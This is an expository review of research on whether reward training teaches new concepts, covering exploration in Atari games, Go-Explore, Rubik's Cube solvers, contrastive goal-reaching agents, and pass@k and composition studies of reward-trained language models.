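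The agent with this bonus scored 8,152 on average after about two billion frames. An agent trained by the same basic method without a bonus scored 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753. A third agent received a bonus for wrongly predicting what would happen next, and scored only 400. It walked back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would end up in.

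In another experiment, Burda and colleagues removed the game's reward and left only the bonus. The agents still found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21. Their game scores also rose for a while, because agents need keys to open the doors to new rooms. A novelty bonus can therefore teach some of the behaviour that a goal requires, even when training doesn't reward the goal itself.

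The bonus did not teach the agent everything it needed to finish the first level. That level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last two doors block the way to the end, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. The agent rarely did this. The bonus also encouraged behaviour that was useless in the game. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous situations were still rare in its experience.

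Part of the progress on this game came from better agents rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same strong agent, and each scored higher than in its original publication, mostly because the agent was better. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts did as well as the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewarded an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors, so that it gains nothing from watching pure noise. This agent made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while Burda and colleagues' method needed 50 million.

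### Returning to saved states

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) describes Go-Explore, a program that finds successful sequences of actions before any network is trained. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that exact state, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. To keep the archive manageable, it treats screens that look alike at low resolution as the same situation. An ordinary agent has to repeat the whole route to a distant room before it can explore further, and its random actions often make it fail on the way.

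The archive yields routes to high scores, but not a policy that works when events depart from those routes. To train such a policy, Ecoffet and colleagues used a *backward algorithm*. The agent starts near the end of a successful route, where it can easily reach the reward, and the starting point moves back as the agent improves. In the task with 20 choices, an agent that started one choice from the end would succeed in half of its attempts. If it learned each choice after one success, it would need about 40 attempts in total instead of a million.

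The trained agents scored 43,791 on average in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with an earlier best of 11,618. When the archive sorted situations by room, position, level and keys instead of by appearance, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. This shows how much a suitable representation helps, but the designers supplied it.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Neither a standard policy-gradient method nor an agent with an exploration bonus received any reward in a billion frames, although the bonus used the same hand-chosen description of the situation as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves with a fiftieth of the experience, and after backward training the robot succeeded in 99% of trials.

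*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combined the two ideas. Its program plays many copies of a game at once with random actions. When a copy fails, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the highest score. If scores tie, it picks the copy in the least familiar situation, as measured by Burda and colleagues' prediction error. The program explored about ten times as efficiently as agents trained to seek novelty. After backward training, its agents set new records in Montezuma's Revenge and two other Atari games among methods that use no game-specific knowledge.

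These results fit the limited reading, since the agents learned once they started training from states where they could reach a reward. But the studies measured scores and did not probe for concepts. Restoring saved states also requires a simulator, at least during training.

### How a lack of reward damages a network

Burda and colleagues report that even random play picks up the first key in Montezuma's Revenge once every few hundred thousand steps. An agent that plays for 200 million frames may therefore find some rewards but fail to learn from them. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) found that networks can lose the ability to learn while they receive no reward.

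They studied networks that predict future reward. The last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers called features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them to make the prediction. Suppose two states have the features (2, 1) and (4, 2). Whatever weights the output layer uses, its prediction for the second state is twice its prediction for the first. If the second state had the features (1, 3) instead, the output layer could predict any pair of values for the two states.

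To measure this flexibility, Lyle and colleagues put the features of n states into a matrix Φ and calculated the *feature rank*:

feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n greater than ε

The singular values measure how strongly the features extend in each of several independent directions, and ε is a small cutoff, usually 0.01. This rank ignores directions in which the features are negligibly small, unlike the ranks Schut and colleagues calculated for AlphaZero's games.

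Feature rank was higher in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where several agents' features collapsed. Lyle and colleagues also found that, in games where a strong agent called Rainbow failed to reach human level, agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to score more. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one unlucky agent's features collapsed, and it learned the game only after they recovered.

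Lyle and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model, in which many output layers with fixed random weights share one set of features. If the reward is always zero, the features at time t are

Φ_t = e^(−t(I − γP)) Φ₀

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards, and I is the identity matrix. All features shrink to zero, and the differences between states shrink faster than whatever the states have in common. The network is learning the correct answer, since zero is the right prediction for every state, but it loses the distinctions that it will need when a reward arrives. Real networks train differently, so the model makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

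As a remedy, the researchers gave the network ten extra outputs and trained each to keep reproducing a scaled-up copy of its initial value, which forces the features to continue distinguishing states. An agent that explored only by occasional random actions had scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge throughout training. With the remedy, the same agent overtook unmodified Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Simply giving the output layer random features did not help Rainbow, so the benefit must come from changes in how the whole network learns. The remedy improved results overall across 57 Atari games but slowed learning in some, including Asteroids.

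*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar benefit for agents that use Burda and colleagues' bonus. In 20 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with a method for keeping the network adaptable earned more reward than agents trained without it.

Training without reward can leave the network less able to learn from its first success, so giving the agent more attempts may not be enough. Lyle and colleagues' remedy helped without giving the agent extra reward or a better way to explore, which shows that infrequent reward is not the only problem.

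### Training backward from the solved Cube

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one is solved. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, point out that an agent starting from random positions might never reach the solution or receive a learning signal. They therefore created training positions by scrambling a solved Cube with random turns. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) refined the method in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*.

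In the later version, a network J estimates how many turns a position s is from the solution. Its training target is

J′(s) = min over a of [1 + J(s_a)]

where s_a is the position after turn a, and J is fixed at 0 for the solved Cube. If a Cube is one turn from the solution, one of the 12 possible turns solves it, and the target is 1 + 0 = 1 (provided the network does not give another neighbour a negative number). Once the network has learned these positions, it can produce correct targets for positions two turns away, and so on. Agostinelli and colleagues observed this order in training, with the network learning to solve Cubes near the solution before more distant ones.

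Each training position was made by applying between 1 and 30 random turns to a solved Cube, so at least one in 30 was a single turn from the solution. Only 12 of the Cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions are that close. The goal was still to solve the Cube, but these training positions gave the network correct targets from the beginning.

The finished program solved all 1,000 test Cubes, each scrambled with at least 1,000 turns, and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. It had trained on 10 billion examples, fewer than one for every four billion possible positions, so it could not have memorised the answers. To solve the Cubes, the program used its network to guide a search that generated 6.6 million positions per Cube on average.

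Both programs often turned one face, turned another, then undid the first turn, a pattern that mathematicians write as aba⁻¹. People use this pattern to move particular pieces without disturbing others. McAleer and colleagues found that the 14 most common three-turn sequences in their program's solutions all had this form. The program also tended to complete a 2×2×2 corner about halfway through a solution, and then match edge pieces with corner pieces before putting them in place, as advanced human players do.

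The pattern made up 13.11% of three-turn sequences in the later program's solutions, compared with 9.15% for a hand-built program that always finds a shortest solution. The puzzle therefore accounts for much of the pattern's use, but not all. When Agostinelli and colleagues gave their program mirror images of the test Cubes, 58.3% of its solutions were mirror images of its solutions to the original Cubes, compared with 74.5% for the hand-built program. These are regularities in behaviour, and search helped to produce them. Neither paper reports probes or interventions that would show whether the network encodes the pattern as a concept.

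Agostinelli and colleagues' method also solved Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light on a 7×7 board switches that light and its neighbours on or off. The correct presses depend on whether the number of lit lights in certain groups is odd or even, so the puzzle involves parity, as Nim does. The program found a shortest solution in every test. Training that starts near the goal may make parity easier to learn, but the program also searched more than a million positions per puzzle, so its network may have learned the rule only roughly.

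Backward training needs a known goal and a way to move away from it. For Sokoban, the researchers had to let the player pull boxes instead of pushing them. The program in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025) also starts from the solved Cube and labels each position with the number of random turns that produced it.

### One distant goal and no reward

In all these cases, researchers either brought the agent closer to the reward or gave it something else to pursue. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained agents that appeared to need neither. An agent controlled a simulated robot arm and received a single observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

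A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the three robot tasks. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, and 15,895 at inserting a peg into a hole. Before that, they learned to move the arm, then push the object, then pick it up. SAC, a standard method, rarely reached the goals even when rewarded for partial progress.

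The agents used *contrastive learning*. One network turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(s′). From a set of candidate states, the networks have to identify the one that really followed, by lowering

loss = −log [ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(s⁺)) / Σ_j exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(s_j)) ]

where s⁺ is the true future state and the sum runs over all the candidates. If there are four candidates and the true one scores 2 while the others score 0, the networks give it a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34. To act, the agent prefers actions for which φ(s, a)·ψ(g) is high, where g is the goal.

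Liu and colleagues had expected this to fail, since an agent that has never seen its goal has no basis for judging how to reach it. They could not fully explain why it worked. Performance dropped when they replaced the two vectors with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, and also when the agents practised on a mixture of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that successful contrastive training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. In that case

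φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = average of ψ(s′)·ψ(g) over future states s′

and an agent that maximises the left side behaves as if it earned a reward for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's.

Before training, all states have similar vectors, so every state resembles the goal. Suppose every vector has length 1 and a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction. Any two states then have a similarity of at least 0.62, which makes it hard to tell which one followed a given action. The shared component doesn't help distinguish them, so training removes it from the states the agent has visited. Those states stop resembling the goal, and the agent moves on to states that still do. After the agent reaches the goal, the states on the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats the route.

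The researchers tested this account by changing the vectors directly. When they gave a patch of a maze the same vector as the goal, the agent visited it far more, and often detoured through it even on successful attempts. When they gave one room the opposite vector, the agent avoided the room and found another route. They also reproduced the behaviour in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a table of vectors instead of a neural network. When they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, trained with the same objective, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

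### Whether these agents refute the limited reading

These agents rule out the claim that useful behaviour can develop only after some reward or success. They don't refute the limited reading, because they still had plenty of signal to learn from, although it came from their own experience instead of from the goal. In every failed attempt, they observed which states followed which actions. The contrastive loss turned these observations into a target at every step, and the resulting vectors gave the agents a changing substitute for reward.

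If this defence counts any feedback that researchers discover afterwards as a learnable signal, the limited reading can explain every success and predicts nothing. To be testable, it has to predict which changes to the feedback will stop an agent from learning while the goal stays the same. The experiments with a single network and with separate similarity scores come close to such a test, and learning became much worse in both. Agents also did better when they always pursued the hard goal than when they practised on easier ones as well, which gives the strong reading some support. Pursuing a distant goal can apparently improve the experience an agent collects, provided the agent has a suitable way to learn from it.

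In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed the goal and rewarded agents for reaching states whose futures the agents' contrastive vectors predicted badly. The agents explored mazes, handled objects and played a survival game without any external reward. This method also depended on having separate vectors.

Contrastive learning can also fail if it uses the wrong comparisons. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found that the standard version often relies on irrelevant features and misses how states are connected in time. They corrected this by changing which states the network has to tell apart. With the new vectors, they could solve any scrambled Rubik's Cube without a separate search algorithm, although the solutions were longer.

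## Language models: new skills or better use of old ones

The agents that learned to reach distant goals started with random weights, as AlphaZero did, so their concepts had to come from their own experience. Language models begin reinforcement learning with a large set of concepts from *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in human text. This makes them the natural test of the selection reading, the view that reward mostly strengthens and recombines existing concepts.

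### Rewarding correct answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's answers. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model usually writes out its reasoning before answering, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is sound.

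A common algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r contains the rewards of the whole group and std(r) is their standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58.

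If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero (a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero). The problem then contributes nothing to training, as in Montezuma's Revenge before the first reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems where the model most needs a new approach. Very rare successes help only a little, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts.

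### Measuring ability with pass@k

To find out whether training extends what a model can do, researchers often use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all failures. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

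Reward training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a *base model*, meaning the model before reward training, solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 falls to 50%.

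### Base models that catch up

This pattern turned up in many real models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, the researchers followed a model with 7 billion weights on maths problems it had not trained on:

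| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME maths competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base models could have guessed some answers, so the researchers read their solutions to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one of the base models' solutions had sound reasoning, and the trained models did no better on this check.

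Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. The decline at large k also isn't universal. When they compared six training algorithms, Reinforce++ produced a model that scored slightly above its base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems.

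The researchers attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the larger number of possible responses in language. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never earn a reward, so it needs pretraining to produce sensible attempts. But pretraining also limits which attempts it makes, and reward can only strengthen reasoning that appears in those attempts. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (*distillation*) solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem, k, that they tested. A network of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems, which suggests that the feedback limited what the model learned from reward.

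These findings have held up for ordinary training on maths problems. Cai and colleagues tested five models, two of them based on the newer Qwen3-8B, and found that standard reward training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then tried three rounds of training in which each model first learned from a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The goal was the same in both cases, so this result fits the limited reading, although the teacher may have supplied some of the missing concepts directly.

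### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew before reward training. The model did arithmetic on remainders after division by 11, with made-up symbols in place of the usual numbers. In *evaluation* problems, it had to apply a list of operations to a known number. In *inversion* problems, it had to find the starting number from the result.

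For example, if adding 3 and then doubling gives 10, the model can find the starting number in two ways. *Forward* reasoning applies the operations to an unknown x and solves 2(x + 3) = 10. *Backward* reasoning undoes them one at a time, from 10 to 5 to 2. Forward reasoning suits evaluation problems, and backward reasoning suits inversion problems. The researchers trained copies of the model to imitate forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of both, then trained the copies with GRPO on longer problems. The table gives the accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO.

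| Strategies taught first | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies learned to match them to the problems within about 40 training steps. The other two each got better at the one strategy they knew but didn't discover the other, even though it would have earned more reward. This is the clearest example of the selection reading. However, each model had only 1.5 billion weights and trained for at most 1,000 steps, so a defender of the strong reading could argue that a longer run might produce the missing strategy.

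### Problems the base model never solved

The selection reading would be in doubt if a trained model reliably solved problems that its base model almost never solves. ProRL, a 2025 study of unusually long reward training, may be such a case. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that this training extended models' abilities on letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. They also note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what produced the improvement. If the base model could solve the same puzzles with more attempts, the result would no longer count against selection.

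Sun and colleagues built a more controlled test called DELTA. Part of it comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of 742 training problems and 100 test problems, a model has to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

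The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for fully correct programs. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests that its program passed, so a program that passed seven tests out of ten earned 0.7 instead of 0. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost none of its programs fully correct. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved less than 1% of problems for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly, and by the end it solved 100% of the test problems.

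The model probably received some feedback during the long plateau. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced at least one success in about half the steps. The partial reward seems to have brought the model far enough for the final reward to start working. Training for the same final goal failed without the partial reward and succeeded with it, which is strong evidence for the limited reading.

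The Qwen3 result in DELTA is weaker evidence that the model acquired a new concept. Programmers often write code that searches a string for a sequence, and Qwen3 may have known how to do this but been unable to express it in the unfamiliar language. Testing the base model on the same problems in an ordinary programming language would help settle whether it already knew how. Elsewhere in DELTA, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but they did badly on problems that required a qualitatively different strategy.

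### Composing known functions

A new skill could also be a combination of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose f sorts the letters of a word and g moves the first two letters to the end. Then f turns "planet" into "aelnpt", and g(f("planet")) is "lnptae". The reverse order, f(g("planet")), gives "aelnpt", so the model has to understand how the functions are nested.

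The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B learned by imitation what each function does on its own. In the second stage, the researchers trained copies of it in different ways, without showing them the definitions again. They tested all the copies on combinations of functions that they had kept out of the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
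|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward, two functions | 64% | 27% |

The model rewarded on pairs of functions could also solve some problems with four or more. A similar model, rewarded on a mixture of single functions and pairs, passed Yue and colleagues' test on problems with five functions. Its lead over the model from the first stage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On easier problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier study. Yuan and colleagues suggest that benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve hide new skills of this kind.

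The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 − 14 + 18. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. After reward training on combinations of string functions, it solved 35%, with no reward training on Countdown itself. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

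Some of the improvement could come from Llama recovering an old skill. It had surely seen nested functions in its pretraining data, but the first stage trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to ignore the rest of a problem. More than half of its errors on three-function problems were cases of ignoring the rest of the problem, and reward training on pairs eliminated these errors. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with their definitions supplied would show how much of the skill it had before the first stage.

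### When reward teaches composition

Much of the apparent disagreement with other experiments on composition comes from differences in what the models practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate maths skills through reward and then mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not be enough, while training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too. Both results are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding, because their model also failed when it practised only single functions.

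The conflict with Krishnamurthy and colleagues is more direct. They used reward to train their model on chains of three to five arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. The model improved substantially if the earlier imitation stage had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all. They conclude that reward doesn't teach composition from scratch, and acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

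The length of the chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while a model that starts with chains of three to five may never earn a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model trained only with rewards stayed below 3% accuracy. Brief supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together used half as many training tokens as the run without supervision. On an easier set of functions, the figures were 48% and 61%.

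Composition also improves on more natural problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs averaged 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the averages were 78% and 58%. These averages are over a few attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many more attempts.

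Results differ between studies. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs from a set of basic operations. A handful of supervised examples that allowed no shortcuts taught the models composition, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. Reward training afterwards preserved the skill but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. By contrast, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extended Yuan and colleagues' string task and found that reward training after supervised training substantially improved accuracy at several depths.

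Even when reward teaches composition, it doesn't teach every kind equally well. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) follows a model as it learns Countdown. The model mastered balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, it remained weak on those with most of the operations on the right, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3)). The reward was the same for any correct expression, so the order must reflect which structures were easier for the model to learn.

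### A model with known pretraining

In most of these studies, nobody knows everything the language model learned in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace one letter with several, or several with one. If "bc" can become "a" and "ae" can become "c", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining included only single steps like these, chained together at random.

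The model then had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, and it was rewarded only if the final letter was correct. It could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. A shortcut such as going directly from "bae" to "a" would save space, but the model had never seen one in training.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reward training, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The model reused many of these shortcuts on later problems.

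The reward did not check whether each step was valid, so the model could have learned false shortcuts instead. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why it mostly didn't. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO changes the step's probability in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid step appears in 1 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, the result is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the step becomes rarer. A model trained only to imitate its own successes is not trained on the failures, so it learns the invalid step along with the rest of the successful attempt. In the experiment, a model trained this way produced many more false shortcuts and stopped improving earlier.

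The model developed shortcuts only if its pretraining data contained several shortening steps in a row. In a control with the same share of shortening steps but fewer in a row, it didn't develop reliable shortcuts. With reward, the model therefore built shortcuts from simpler procedures it had already begun to learn. The feedback was also favourable, since 60% of the training problems could be solved with single steps.

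The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using made-up names for the logical operations. Before reward training, the model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which works because "Y xor Y" is always false. Training had never demonstrated or required this shortcut. Qwen3 had probably seen the rule under its usual name in pretraining, but the model trained from scratch could not have seen its own shortcuts anywhere.

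These problems were hard because of the limit on length. With more space, the pretrained models might have solved many of them one step at a time. The experiments therefore show that reward can produce new and more efficient procedures, but not that it can produce the ability to solve an entirely new kind of problem. A reusable shortcut can still count as a concept, defined as a function that works on new cases.

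The 2026 results therefore count against the claim that reward can only make existing solutions more frequent. They are compatible with a broader selection reading that includes recombination, because in every success the model already had the components. They also fit the limited reading, because whether a model combined those components depended on whether it could earn some reward early on. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the same limits may not apply to the leading systems. Language models proved major open conjectures in 2026, but the proofs alone do not show which stage of training supplied the concepts.

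### New features or redirected ones

Comparing a model before and after training can show more directly what changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

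They had to do this for only about 4% of tokens. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%, so the combination achieved about nine-tenths of the trained model's improvement. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the combination kept more of the base model's variety.

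The base model can evidently produce most of a solution itself once something directs it at certain points. But training did more than strengthen its preference for answers it already favoured. When the researchers sampled from the base model in a way that exaggerates its preferences, it improved little on easier problems and not consistently on AIME. The experiment does not show how the trained model makes its choices. It could have developed a new concept, such as that of a failed line of reasoning, which affects only a few tokens.

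Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether training taught it new skills or better use of old ones. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that training for reasoning gives new uses to representations the base model already has. Zhang and colleagues cite similar work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models can already perform, such as checking their work.

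*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compared base and reasoning-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and modelled their activations as moving between a small number of states while they worked through a problem. The reasoning-trained models had more differentiated patterns of movement between states, while other changes, such as how long a model stayed in one state, varied from model to model. Transferring these dynamics into base models improved their results on difficult problems. The base models could use the transferred dynamics, which fits the idea that training reorganises existing abilities, but the dynamics themselves may be new.

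Training a model to reason can also include having it imitate another model's solutions, which Yue and colleagues found has a different effect from training with reward. Comparing the internals of two models can therefore show what reward contributes only if reward training is the only difference between them, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' models.

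## Whether reward guarantees success, and success guarantees the concept

The strong reading claims first that a system rewarded for a goal will achieve it, given enough training, and second that a system that achieves the goal must have the concepts the goal requires. The failures in Nim and Montezuma's Revenge count only against the first claim, because the agents there did not achieve their goals. Mathematical proofs support a version of the second.

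In Nim, success can reveal a concept. Whenever an expert makes a winning move, the binary digits in which the heap's old and new sizes differ give the nim-sum, so an observer can work it out from the move, however the expert chose it. A champion that has memorised one opening move does not reveal the nim-sum of other positions.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which action a leads from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state exactly, has at least two actions, and can eventually reach any state from any other. A *world model* here is an approximation of all these probabilities.

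The agent receives its goal as an instruction, such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

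|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.0075 for depth 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times, and its first action commits it to a bet that the door will open either at most r times or more than r times. When r = 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance of being right, so a perfect agent chooses it. When r = 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. From this switch, the researcher can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the lever works between about 26% and 36% of the time. More pulls would narrow the range.

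Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not extend to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be achieved by the next step, even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the *good regulator theorem*, a 1970 result that people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. They point out that the policy in that theorem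 could choose the same action in every state.

Even a far-sighted agent can be ignorant of rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. KataGo's blindness to rings is a similar case, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, it loses a share

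δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

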